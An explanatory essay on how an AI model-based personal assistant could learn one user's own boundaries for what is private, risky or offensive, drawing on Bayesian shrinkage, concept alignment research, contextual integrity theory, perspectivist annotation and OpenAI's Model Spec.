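# How an assistant can learn one user's own sense of what is private, risky or offensive

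## What a personal concept boundary is

A concept boundary is the line between the cases a person counts as falling under a word and those they do not. Almost everyone draws this line in the same place for "triangle", but people draw it in different places for "private", "risky" and "offensive". These differences matter when a personal assistant has to act on such a word. Here, a personal assistant is a program built on a large language model that reads a user's mail, answers messages and fills in forms on the user's behalf.

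Suppose two users, Ingrid and Paul, each tell their assistant not to share anything private. A plumber then writes to ask for a phone number. Ingrid considers her phone number private and would be annoyed if the assistant sent it. Paul considers only his medical records private and would be annoyed if he missed the plumber because the assistant withheld his number. Both use the word correctly, but the population norm, meaning the judgment that most people make about a case, can be right for at most one of them here. The assistant needs to know each user's personal boundary, which is where that user, rather than most people, draws the line between what is private and what isn't.

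One remedy is to have users list what they don't want shared. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants marked in a survey which personal information they did not want shared, and the agent had no access to the marked items. This works well when someone can name every item in advance, but ordinary correspondence often includes items that nobody listed, such as a photograph that shows a child's school or a remark about a friend's divorce. The assistant then has to infer whether the user would want the item shared from what the user has already let it see, which is usually not much.

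### Concept and value

Ingrid and Paul differ in concept, meaning they disagree about which things are private. People can also differ in value, meaning how much they mind sharing something private. A third user might agree with Ingrid that a phone number is private and still give it out for a small discount. This user's behavior would look the same as Paul's, since both share the number.

Research on financial risk has a compact way of writing the distinction. Weber and Hsee (1998), in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, start from the formula

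WTP = V − bR

where WTP is the most a person would pay for a risky investment, V is the return the person expects from it, R is how risky it seems to that person, and b is how much the person dislikes risk. Two people can offer different prices because they see different amounts of risk (R) or because they mind the same risk to different degrees (b). The price alone does not reveal which.

Weber and Hsee therefore asked students in the United States, China, Germany and Poland for both a maximum price for each of twelve investments and a rating of its riskiness from 0 to 100. The Chinese students offered $487 on average and the Americans $320, a difference usually taken to mean that the Chinese were more willing to take risks. The Chinese students also rated the same investments as less risky, at 41.9 on average against 52.2. Once the analysis accounted for each student's own risk ratings,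 most students in every country disliked risk as they perceived it, and the share who did so did not differ significantly between countries. Most of the apparent difference in taste for risk therefore came from differences in how risky people thought the investments were, though there was also weak, inconclusive evidence of a difference in b.

The same separation is possible for individuals. In *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, Blais and Weber (2006) asked respondents how likely they would be to do each of 30 activities, such as taking a weekend sky-diving class, and how risky each one seemed. The relation between the two answers gives the respondent's attitude to risk. A designer could ask a similar pair of questions about privacy.

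*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system cannot share people's values until it shares the concepts in which people hold them. The paper is mainly about gaps between machines and people in general, such as an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to snow in the background. Gaps between two people's concepts are usually harmless. If one person thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one, they still understand each other well enough. But the paper grants that shared experience often fails to settle what two people mean by "love" or "democracy". "Private" seems closer to those words than to "apple".

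### Three ways boundaries can differ

In a rough model of how someone applies a word, the person looks at several features of a case, gives each a weight, adds them up, and applies the word if the total passes a threshold. Two people can differ in this model in their thresholds, their weights, or which features they look at.

**Two users can share a scale but set different thresholds on it.** Privacy gives the clearest example. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any disclosure by its level of detail and by how easily a reader could identify the person concerned. An assistant explaining a missed meeting could write that its user was unwell, mention a chronic illness, or name the diagnosis and the drugs the user takes. Ingrid might accept only the vaguest version and Paul the middle one as well, though they agree on which versions reveal more.

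**Different weights on the features.** Weber and Hsee imagine one investor who judges risk by how widely the outcomes vary and another who judges it by the largest possible loss. One investment in their study had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $374 and a worst outcome of losing $50. Another had a standard deviation of $349 but a 1% chance of losing $1,600. The investor who looks at spread would judge the first slightly riskier, while the one who looks at the worst loss would judge the second much riskier. Because they rank the two investments in opposite orders, changing either investor's threshold for what counts as risky would not remove the disagreement.

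A person may sort cases by a distinction that others do not make. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) shows eight people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how offensive they found a comment that calls women's studies dumb and tells the reader to stop defending their degree. Four people gave it the highest rating, three gave it the lowest, and one chose the middle, so the mean of 3.25 is close to only one person's rating. Some raters may have read the comment as an insult to a person and others as an opinion about an academic subject, though the ratings alone cannot confirm this. If a user does sort remarks this way, an assistant that scores only the rudeness of the words has no feature for that distinction, and reweighting its existing features will not create one.

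The difference between thresholds and weights also shows up in how people use ordinary words. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, asked 250 students which of 24 items belonged in each of eight categories, among them sports, fish and furniture. If people differ only in threshold, and the items are ordered from least to most widely accepted, each person's answers should be a run of "no" followed by a run of "yes", apart from some noise. Only the switching point should vary between people. Verheyen and Storms fitted a statistical model that could also split the students into groups, each with its own ordering of the items, and they accepted an extra group only when it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

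One group of students was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture, but the other five categories needed two or three. The students split almost evenly on sports. One half was more willing to count darts, which has rules and takes place indoors, and the other half was more willing to count hiking, which is strenuous. But the two halves' orderings correlated at 0.91, so they shared most of the concept and disagreed about a handful of items. Personal boundaries are probably similar, though "sports" is a much less contested word than "offensive".

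Verheyen and Storms could not tell whether their groups held different concepts or shared one concept but gave some of its features almost no weight. The distinction between weighting features differently and grouping things differently is similarly unclear. For an assistant, the practical question is whether it represents the relevant feature at all.

### Learning a boundary from few judgments

Not every disagreement about what is offensive reflects a difference in personal boundaries. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates several causes of disagreement, using short remarks that two people label as offensive or not. They label "You're being ridiculous" differently, and each gives the same label when asked again, so their thresholds really do differ. Neither can settle on a label for "Oh, that's just perfect" because it depends on the context. In another case, both consider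 sarcasm offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it. Sometimes a person gives a label that they would reject on a second look.

A single judgment is a noisy measure of where someone's boundary lies, because people make slips and change their minds. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) had 60 students sort the same items in two sessions and found that they were frequently inconsistent between sessions, partly because they had switched criteria.

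The standard way to learn from noisy readings is Bayesian. The assistant starts with a prior, a distribution over the places where a new user's boundary might lie, based on what is known about people in general. Each judgment then shifts probability toward the boundaries that would have made that judgment likely:

P(boundary | judgments) ∝ P(judgments | boundary) × P(boundary)

Before the user has judged anything, the prior is all there is. This situation is the cold start.

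A simplified example shows how the updating behaves. Put every piece of information on a scale of sensitivity from 0 to 10, and let a user's threshold be the point from which that user counts information as private. Thresholds in the population follow a normal distribution with mean 6 and variance 1. Ingrid's threshold is 3. Each of her judgments gives a reading of it with noise of variance 4. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the population mean and the mean of her own readings, and the weight on her readings after n judgments is

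w = n / (n + 4)

The 4 in this formula is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Noisier judgments would slow the learning, and a more varied population would speed it up, because the population average would predict any one person's threshold less accurately. For simplicity, we can assume that Ingrid's readings average exactly 3 and compare her with a more typical user whose threshold and average reading are both 5.

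| Judgments | Weight on the user's own data | Estimate for Ingrid (true threshold 3) | Estimate for the typical user (true threshold 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

If a phone number sits at 4 on the scale, the assistant will treat Ingrid's as shareable until her ninth judgment about other matters, when the estimate first drops below 4. After n judgments, the remaining error is 4/(n + 4) times the user's distance from the population mean. The assistant's estimates are therefore least accurate at first for the most unusual users, who also need the most judgments to reach any given level of accuracy. Ingrid needs 20 before the error falls to half a point, while the typical user needs 4. The assistant can't detect this difference from its calculated uncertainty, which in this model depends only on the number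 of judgments and so is the same for both users.

Statisticians know this as the Clemente problem, after the baseball player Roberto Clemente. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) revisits a well-known set of batting averages for 18 players early in the 1970 season. Clemente was hitting .400, and the mean was .265. The standard method, which has the same form as the example above, predicted that he would hit .290 for the rest of the season, but he hit .346. Overall, pulling every player toward the mean still gave far better predictions than relying on each player's own early average. The prediction for Clemente was too low because a normal prior moves everyone toward the mean by the same proportion. Raising the prior variance does not solve this, because it weakens the pull on every player, including those whose early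 form was luck.

Pericchi and Perez recommend priors with heavier tails, which give exceptional cases a higher probability. Under a double exponential prior, the pull toward the mean stops growing beyond a certain distance. Under a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the pull fades as the individual's data move further from the mean, and the prediction for Clemente rose to .314. The Cauchy prior was less accurate for Frank Howard, who also started well, at .356, but then fell back to .276. It predicted .291, while the normal prior predicted .282. A designer who gives an assistant such a prior accepts some overreaction to ordinary users in return for noticing unusual ones sooner.

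The example is simplified. Real users say yes or no to particular cases instead of reporting a number, so a case near the boundary is much more informative than an obvious one. Methods for real data also have to handle different weights or groupings, which a single threshold cannot represent.

### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

In the example, the error shrinks as judgments accumulate. But more data may not help if the assistant interprets everything the user does using the wrong concept. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what a person wants from what they do.

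The usual method infers which rewards would make the observed behaviour sensible. It computes P(R | behaviour), where R is the rewards the person attaches to outcomes, and assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the situation. But people often plan with a simplified picture, which Rane and colleagues call a construal. For example, someone may stand in a bike lane because they have not noticed it. An observer who assumes that everyone sees the lane has to conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

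In the paper's longer example, Alice is looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she does not know the building is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant. The observer, who knows the building is unlocked, wrongly infers that she prefers the restaurant. This error is systematic because it runs in one direction, and the observer becomes more certain of it each time she repeats the choice.

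The correction is to infer both unknowns together. Writing C for the construal, the observer computes

P(R, C | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, C) × P(R, C)

and so keeps two explanations of the restaurant trip in play, that Alice prefers it and that she thinks the bakery is out of reach. Rane and colleagues also derive a ceiling on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring construals. It grows with the mismatch between the real situation and the person's picture of it, and with a factor γ/(1 − γ)², where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 90, and at 0.99 it is 9,900. The ceiling gives the possible damage, which need not be the typical damage.

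To see whether the error arises in practice, they simulated walkers in small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the blocks had notches that a walker could pass through, but some walkers treated every block as solid. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred pink but overlooked the notches, so it reached pink in only one of three mazes, where an open path led to it. The rewards-only method confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method got the preference right. When walkers understood the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

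One hundred people then watched the same routes and judged whether each walker realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. In the hard scenario, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and at 0.757 with the rewards-only method, but those correlations rest on only four scenarios. Participants had also read in the instructions that walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know to look for one, but it is less clear whether they do so unprompted.

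This work also differs from personal boundaries in that a walker who overlooks a notch is mistaken about the maze, while Paul is not mistaken about his phone number. The structure of the inference is still the same. Suppose the assistant has seen Paul give his number to a plumber, a courier and a shop. If it assumes that everyone counts phone numbers as private, it will infer that Paul cares little for privacy, and it may then send out his medical records, the one thing he wanted to protect. If it jointly infers what he counts as private and how much he values privacy, it can allow that he cares a great deal but counts few things as private. Seeing him share his number again cannot distinguish between these explanations. Seeing him refuse once to share a test result can help a lot, much as the single maze with an open path did for the walker.

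### In-context learning and the F1 score

Most current attempts to fit a language model to one user rely on in-context learning instead of computing these probabilities explicitly. The model uses examples placed in its prompt and is not retrained. Guo and colleagues, for instance, give the model up to six scenarios that a user has already judged and ask it to predict the same user's decisions in a new one. They compare these predictions with those the model makes without any history, which is the cold start again. Any prior the model applies in that case comes from its training and has not been specified as a mean and a variance.

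Studies of such predictions often report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100%. Suppose a user would call 10 of 100 messages offensive, and the assistant flags 8, of which 6 are among the user's 10. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that the user would call offensive, is 75%. Its recall, the share of the user's 10 that it flagged, is 60%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 67%. Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, is 94%, but an assistant that never flagged anything would still have 90% accuracy, with an F1 score of zero. F1 is useful mainly when the cases that matter are rare. It gives equal weight to missed cases and needless flags, but Paul would not consider them equally bad for his medical records.

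## The case for shared norms and the case for the user's own line

Even if an assistant knew exactly where Ingrid draws the line, it would need a reason to act on her line instead of the one most people would draw. Some researchers think an assistant should judge by shared norms, and others think it should follow the user. Each side can cite a developed theory of privacy, and the two theories agree on more than one might expect. A rule can also combine the two approaches, for example by letting users move the line only within fixed limits.

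### Contextual integrity

The main theory behind shared norms is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell Tech, introduced in 2004. The theory distinguishes privacy from secrecy, because people share personal information all the time with doctors, employers and friends, and social life depends on it. In this theory, sharing violates privacy only when it breaks the norms of its context, such as health care, education or friendship.

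In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five parameters. The table applies them to Ingrid's plumber and to a mortgage application, an example from Nissenbaum's *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015). Nissenbaum calls the condition of sharing the "transmission principle".

| Parameter | Mortgage application | Ingrid's plumber |
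|---|---|---|
| Data type | The contents of a credit report | A phone number |
| Subject | The applicant | Ingrid |
| Sender | The credit bureau | The assistant, on Ingrid's behalf |
| Recipient | The bank | The plumber |
| Condition of sharing | The applicant has signed a waiver | The plumber needs the number to arrange a repair |

A change in any one parameter can turn an acceptable flow of information into a violation. A plumber may have a customer's phone number but should not sell it to a marketing firm. A camera on a public street records only what a passer-by could see, but it changes the condition of sharing, because the people it films can no longer see who is watching them.

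The question "Is a phone number private?" is therefore incomplete. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of data practices. All five parameters affected their judgments, and different people could read a description differently if it left one out. Some users who seem to disagree about what is private may be picturing different recipients.

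### Why norms and not preferences

A common alternative defines privacy as control over one's own information. Nissenbaum objects that this view "mistakes one aspect of the right for its entirety". Consent from the person the information describes is only one possible condition for sharing it. Tax authorities can require people to report their earnings without their consent, and in her view this does not reduce their privacy. Nissenbaum (2007) also stresses that people act in social roles, and what someone may properly ask or tell depends on whether they are acting as a doctor, a friend or a customer.

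Nissenbaum grounds privacy in norms mainly because the way information flows affects more people than the person it is about. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid treatment, and others can then catch their illnesses. Secret ballots protect voters from intimidation and also protect the election. By the same reasoning, Nissenbaum accepts that health officials may sometimes need a patient's information against the patient's wishes, to trace a toxic chemical or contain an infection.

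In her theory of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum presumes that established norms already balance the interests involved, though new evidence can defeat this presumption. When a new practice breaks a norm, she compares the two by how they affect the people concerned, how they fare by values such as fairness and freedom, and how well they serve the purposes of the context, such as curing disease. Appealing to contextual integrity is therefore different from appealing to a majority vote, because a population norm is at best evidence of the contextual norm.

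Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, also doubts that individual choice is informed enough for privacy policies to rely on it as they do. Clearer notices would not solve this, because people cannot understand all the facts they would need to make a real choice. A user who sets rules for an assistant has the same problem if the assistant passes information to services the user has never heard of.

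One practical argument for shared norms is predictability, since they protect a sender no matter whose inbox she writes to. A friend who writes to Paul about her divorce expects him to treat the news as friends generally do. She cannot see his user profile, the stored information his assistant receives about him, and has no reason to guess that he counts only medical records as private. If the assistant applied Paul's boundary to his whole inbox, it might forward her message to anyone who asked about her.

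Shared norms also treat users more equally. An assistant that learns from corrections will work best for people who have time to correct it and can explain what they want changed, and everyone else will get weaker protection.

Finally, during the cold start, when an assistant knows little about a new user, its best guess is usually what most people would want. Even the personalized filter for hateful content in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) starts every new user at the population median and reaches full confidence in the user's own profile only after 100 items. This reason for relying on norms weakens with each judgment the user makes, whereas Paul's friend needs protection however well the assistant knows Paul.

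### Making a shared default legitimate

Medical confidentiality developed over centuries, but the maker of an assistant has to choose shared defaults before anyone has used the product. A shared default is how the assistant behaves for everyone until a user changes it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to use more than the company's own opinion in choosing the defaults in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

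OpenAI recruited over 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant considered 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal response may be a matter of opinion, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, which the participants did not review.

The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty and fairness. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People disagree about what is offensive in most of these areas. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules higher in the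 document's hierarchy.

This gives the defaults some public backing, though the 80% figure may overstate it. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the document. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, and they had judged each response without weighing wider effects such as large-scale political persuasion.

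The average also doesn't show how the disagreement is distributed. If most participants disagree with the document about the same fifth of cases, a better default could satisfy them, but a new default would mainly change who is dissatisfied if a minority disagrees with it about most cases. OpenAI acknowledges that for some disagreements no single default would satisfy everyone, which is partly why it offers personalization.

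### Dissent as a perspective

The opposing view starts with the people whom a default leaves dissatisfied. To train a classifier for offensive language, developers pay annotators to label examples, and they have usually kept only the label that most annotators chose, which treats the minority as mistaken. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argued for perspectivism, the view that a dissenting label can be a legitimate perspective. Weak perspectivists collect many labels but still combine them into one, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train or test a model.

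Basile and colleagues point out that the majority can be wrong when a case is hard and real experts are few. Majority labels also make the opinion of whichever group has the most annotators look like objective advice. Annotators' disagreements follow patterns that carelessness would not produce. When researchers grouped the annotators of a hate-speech dataset by how similarly they labelled, the patterns helped identify the annotators' social backgrounds.

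*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that people keep disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another even as more ratings are collected, and that noise alone cannot explain the disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, reports that moral values influence what people find offensive more than geographic or cultural background does.

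However, some disagreement between annotators is error rather than a difference in perspective. Xu and Jurgens also cite a finding that annotators respond inconsistently about a quarter of the time, and Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Much perspectivist work also models groups rather than individuals. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), for example, links strong perspectivism to predictions based on annotators' characteristics, in a setting where judgments differ by party, race and gender. But Xu and Jurgens warn that group membership does not reliably predict how an individual judges, so a separate default for each group would still suit many users poorly.

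Even if a dissenter is not mistaken, it also does not follow that an assistant should act on the dissent. Paul and his friend may disagree about whether her divorce is private without either being mistaken, and the assistant still has to choose whether to treat it as private.

### Ownership and autonomy

Sandra Petronio's Communication Privacy Management theory suggests a reason to side with the user, at least about the user's own information. *Conceptualization and Operationalization* (Petronio and Child, 2020) explains that people believe they own their private information and have the right to control it. They think of it as inside a boundary and follow rules about when to open that boundary. Anyone they tell becomes a co-owner, whom they expect to respect their rules about who else may know, how much to pass on, and how far to use independent judgment. When this arrangement breaks down,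 the result is "turbulence", which one study linked to anger, fear and sadness.

An assistant that reads a user's mail is much like a co-owner of the information in it. According to Petronio et al., in *Communication privacy management theory*, owners see co-owners as having a fiduciary responsibility, a duty to handle the information on the owner's behalf.

This theory describes what people believe and do. It does not prove that people have a right to control their information, even if they feel they own it. The usual argument for such a right is based on autonomy, since people run their own lives partly by choosing how to present themselves to others. A man may tell his brother about a debt and hide it from his employer, and he usually has to live with the consequences of both decisions. An assistant that overrides him takes away some of his control over his own life, even if it chooses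 well.

Defenders of norms can reply that autonomy also depends on norms. Roessler (2013), in *Friends, Connections, and Social Norms*, argues that privacy norms protect autonomy because they let people present themselves differently to different people. The man can confide in his brother because brothers generally keep such things to themselves. People also don't invent their rules alone. Petronio and Child describe a study of miscarriage in which social rules, such as not announcing a pregnancy too soon, shaped how people thought they should talk about their loss.

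### Misfit in both directions

A norm can allow too much or too little for a particular user. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant that asks for a phone number to complete a booking. Most people find this acceptable, but a user who has usually refused such requests may want to refuse this one.

*It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the opposite error. The study used 60 scenarios from a collection of disclosures that break established privacy norms. In one, a friend's AI agent tells a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. One participant accepted two general versions of the message and rejected two more detailed ones. An agent that treated the norm as a ban would have withheld even the versions this participant accepted.

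Withholding sensitive information can harm a user, even when it seems safer than sharing it. Petronio and Child describe a study of undocumented young people who disclosed their immigration status to get support. An assistant that always treated this status as too sensitive to mention could keep such a user from getting help.

They also describe young women on their parents' health insurance who feared their parents would learn about stigmatized treatment. The women put off care, paid for covered services themselves, or lied, even though they understood that their parents had a claim to the information as policy holders. Both sides can use this study, because it shows both an accepted norm that fits some people badly and the damage to health care that Nissenbaum expects when information reaches the wrong people. She could answer that the norm should change, but that would not help a patient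 who needs treatment now.

Many everyday situations have no clear norm. Nissenbaum notes that courts and hospitals have detailed rules about information, while informal gatherings and beauty parlors have few, and that explicit norms probably cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life. Much of a personal assistant's work falls in settings with few rules, where it will follow either the user's line or one that its maker has drawn.

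It therefore matters who decides what the norm is. Nissenbaum acknowledges the objection that some norms become established because they suit the powerful, and hopes her method of evaluation will expose them. Diamantis (2025) is less hopeful in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. A judge who applies the theory to a new technology must find a familiar context to compare it with and then weigh broad values, and a well-funded company can argue for the answer it wants at both steps. With assistants, the company would often be both the interested party and the judge. Following the user's own line does not guarantee protection either, since companies have long obtained consent through terms that few people read. Diamantis also concedes that every rival theory may be worse.

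### Overruling the user

Suppose Paul wants to send his date of birth to a running club, and most people would object to sending theirs. Their objection alone does not seem to be a reason to overrule him. Many privacy norms restrict what others may do with a person's information. For example, a doctor may not tell a patient's employer about an illness, but the patient may. Nissenbaum also allows that in an app for friends, the subject's consent could reasonably be the condition for every flow of information. So where only Paul's interests are at stake, the decision will often be his under contextual integrity.

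Other people's objections can still be useful evidence. Those who object may know that fraudsters use dates of birth to impersonate people, while Paul may not. That is a good reason for the assistant to warn him or ask whether he is sure, but a much weaker reason to refuse once he has understood the warning and said yes.

An assistant that overrules Paul needs a different kind of reason, such as harm to someone else. His genetic test results, for example, also reveal facts about his sister. A voter who can prove how he voted can sell his vote, so a democracy cannot let each voter decide whether to keep his ballot secret. In these cases the likely harm matters more than the number of people who object. Gajewska and colleagues similarly keep platform-wide safety standards for offensive content alongside each user's own thresholds.

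### When the user's line is a guess

The argument from autonomy supports respecting decisions that people have made, but an assistant would often be acting on guesses about their boundaries. Guo and colleagues note that people often express their boundaries through particular decisions rather than comprehensive rules. If the assistant sends Ingrid's address to a courier because she once gave it to a florist, she hasn't made any decision about the courier. Calling this her choice would be misleading, especially if the guess was wrong.

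However, an assistant that applies the population norm to Ingrid has not consulted her either. Both methods guess what she would want, so when she has stated no boundary, the more accurate guess is the better one to use. Flemings and colleagues found that models predicted users' decisions better from those users' earlier decisions than from general norms. If the assistant wrongly withholds an address, Ingrid can still send it herself, which makes that error easier to recover from than sending an address she cannot take back.

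Respect for a user's autonomy can indirectly justify acting on a guess if the user has authorized the assistant to guess. People already give each other such permission, for instance by saying "tell whoever you trust". In another study that Petronio and Child describe, adoptees who had reunited with their birth mothers expected the mothers to anticipate what to reveal and what to conceal. Some users may want the same from an assistant. Their permission would mean little unless they could see what the assistant has inferred, correct it, and withdraw the permission.

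Flemings and colleagues also want the assistant to escalate a decision, or hand it back to the user, when earlier decisions do not settle it. It cannot escalate every case, because frequent interruptions cause "privacy fatigue", in which people disengage and lose effective control of their data. Frequent requests also do little for a user's autonomy if the user approves them all without reading them.

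### Where the views part

Much of this dispute depends on facts. If people mostly agree once all five parameters are fixed, shared norms will serve nearly everyone, and an assistant has little to gain from learning individual lines. If people disagree but also change their minds from week to week, there may be no steady line to learn. Even a steady line is useful only if an assistant can infer it from the few judgments a user is willing to give. The case for learning a user's line also depends on whether users would notice and correct the assistant's mistakes and understand the risks of what they approve.

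Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Xu and Jurgens call the choice of whose perspectives to preserve a normative question, and so is the question of how much say Paul's friend should have over what his assistant does with her message. People can also disagree about whether users should be free to make choices that most others think unwise, and about whether it is worse to misjudge one user individually or to apply a default known to misfit some users.

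## The case for following the user within fixed limits

An assistant that follows Paul's view on his own date of birth, but not on test results that reveal facts about his sister, is already applying a third rule: follow the user within fixed limits that no user can change. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023 and then published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, sets out an influential version of this view.

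Kirk and colleagues first criticize how few people set the current norms. Developers train a language model toward the behavior they want, a process called alignment, and then give every user the same defaults. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, but the feedback behind the defaults has typically come from fewer than 100 people, following guidelines written by a few developers and researchers. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". OpenAI's later survey drew on a much wider group, but OpenAI also used it to choose one set of defaults for everyone.

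Kirk and colleagues propose adapting the model to each user. A language model writes by predicting each word from the words before it, which they express as p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎). A personalized model also takes account of the user, Uᵢ:

p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ)

This formula does not limit how far the user's preferences can change the output. Any limits must come from outside it, and the case for them depends on what personalization might do.

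### Benefits and risks

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | Efficiency, usefulness, respect for the user's values, autonomy, companionship | Effort, dependency, reinforced biases, profiling, treating the model as human, loss of privacy |
| For society | Inclusion, representation of diverse views, wider participation, productivity | Unequal access, polarization, malicious use, lost jobs, environmental costs |

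Kirk and colleagues compiled this list from earlier surveys of AI harms, research on social media and recommender systems, and experiments in steering language models. They did not rank the items by likelihood or severity, so the list covers possible benefits and risks without estimating which are greater. A benefit and a risk often have the same cause. For example, people are more likely to depend on a more useful assistant, and an assistant can learn what a user considers private only by seeing some of it.

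The effort of correcting an assistant matters particularly for personal boundaries. The people whom the defaults fit worst have the most to correct, and Kirk and colleagues worry that this work will fall mainly on minority communities. An assistant can spare users the work by inferring their preferences from their behavior, but that makes profiling more likely. Kirk and colleagues also don't assume that users would endorse the result on reflection.

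### Three tiers of limits

Their solution is a hierarchy with three tiers, in which no rule in a lower tier may violate one in a higher tier.

The first tier of limits is the law, which forbids content such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide, whatever the user prefers. Companies and developer communities control the second tier, which covers legal behavior that is contested or risky for society. One developer might allow "anti-woke" jokes and assistants with far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. Users decide the rest, such as the reading level, the style and what the assistant remembers.

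Most disagreements about what is private, risky or offensive fall into the second tier, where the framework gives the least guidance. Kirk and colleagues list factors a company might consider there, including ethics, community norms and profit, but offer no test of whether it has set its limits well. They briefly suggest how several philosophers might judge personalization. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, users could choose freely as long as they harmed no one else. Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might also ask whether the choice served the common good. Mill's principle would probably permit a user to hear only one political side, even though that choice could fail the common-good test.

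### How OpenAI writes its limits down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows in detail how one company fills in the second tier. It gives every rule one of five levels of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones.

| Level | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | Only OpenAI, for instance to suit a particular product or the user's age |
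| Developer | A company that builds a product on the model |
| User | The user or the developer, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | The user or the developer, explicitly or through context such as past conversations |

For a user, the first three levels contain fixed limits and the last two contain shared defaults. OpenAI tries to put as many rules as it can at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Root rules are mostly prohibitions concerning catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law, and attempts to undermine the hierarchy.

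The October 2025 version also includes a promise that customization and personalization in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override a principle above the guideline level. Read literally, this would stop users from changing user-level defaults, which exist so that users can change them. It more likely means that what the assistant has learned about a user can change only the guidelines, while a user-level default changes only when the user asks for it. OpenAI encourages outside developers to make the same promise but does not require it, so another company's assistant may behave differently even if it runs on the same model.

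OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

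OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec changed the layout more than the limits. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red-line" principles unchanged. These include the promise about personalization. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), which also compares the two versions, reports that the five levels remain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes most rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

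Some of the changes affect personal boundaries. OpenAI dropped most of its rules about style, and style should now follow the user's preferences. It also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly set it aside. By default, the model still needs explicit and specific permission before it imposes a large unexpected burden on the user or harms others in ways that violate social norms.

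The largest addition in OpenAI's updated Model Spec covers what a model may conclude from memories and past conversations. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user describes it as one. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority.

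OpenAI has also adopted Nissenbaum's term "contextual integrity". In its example, a user who once told the model that she was pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, adds that the message is about changing the restaurant, and the model must not mention the pregnancy. Few people would disagree, so the example fits Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The decision would be harder if the user had already told half her team.

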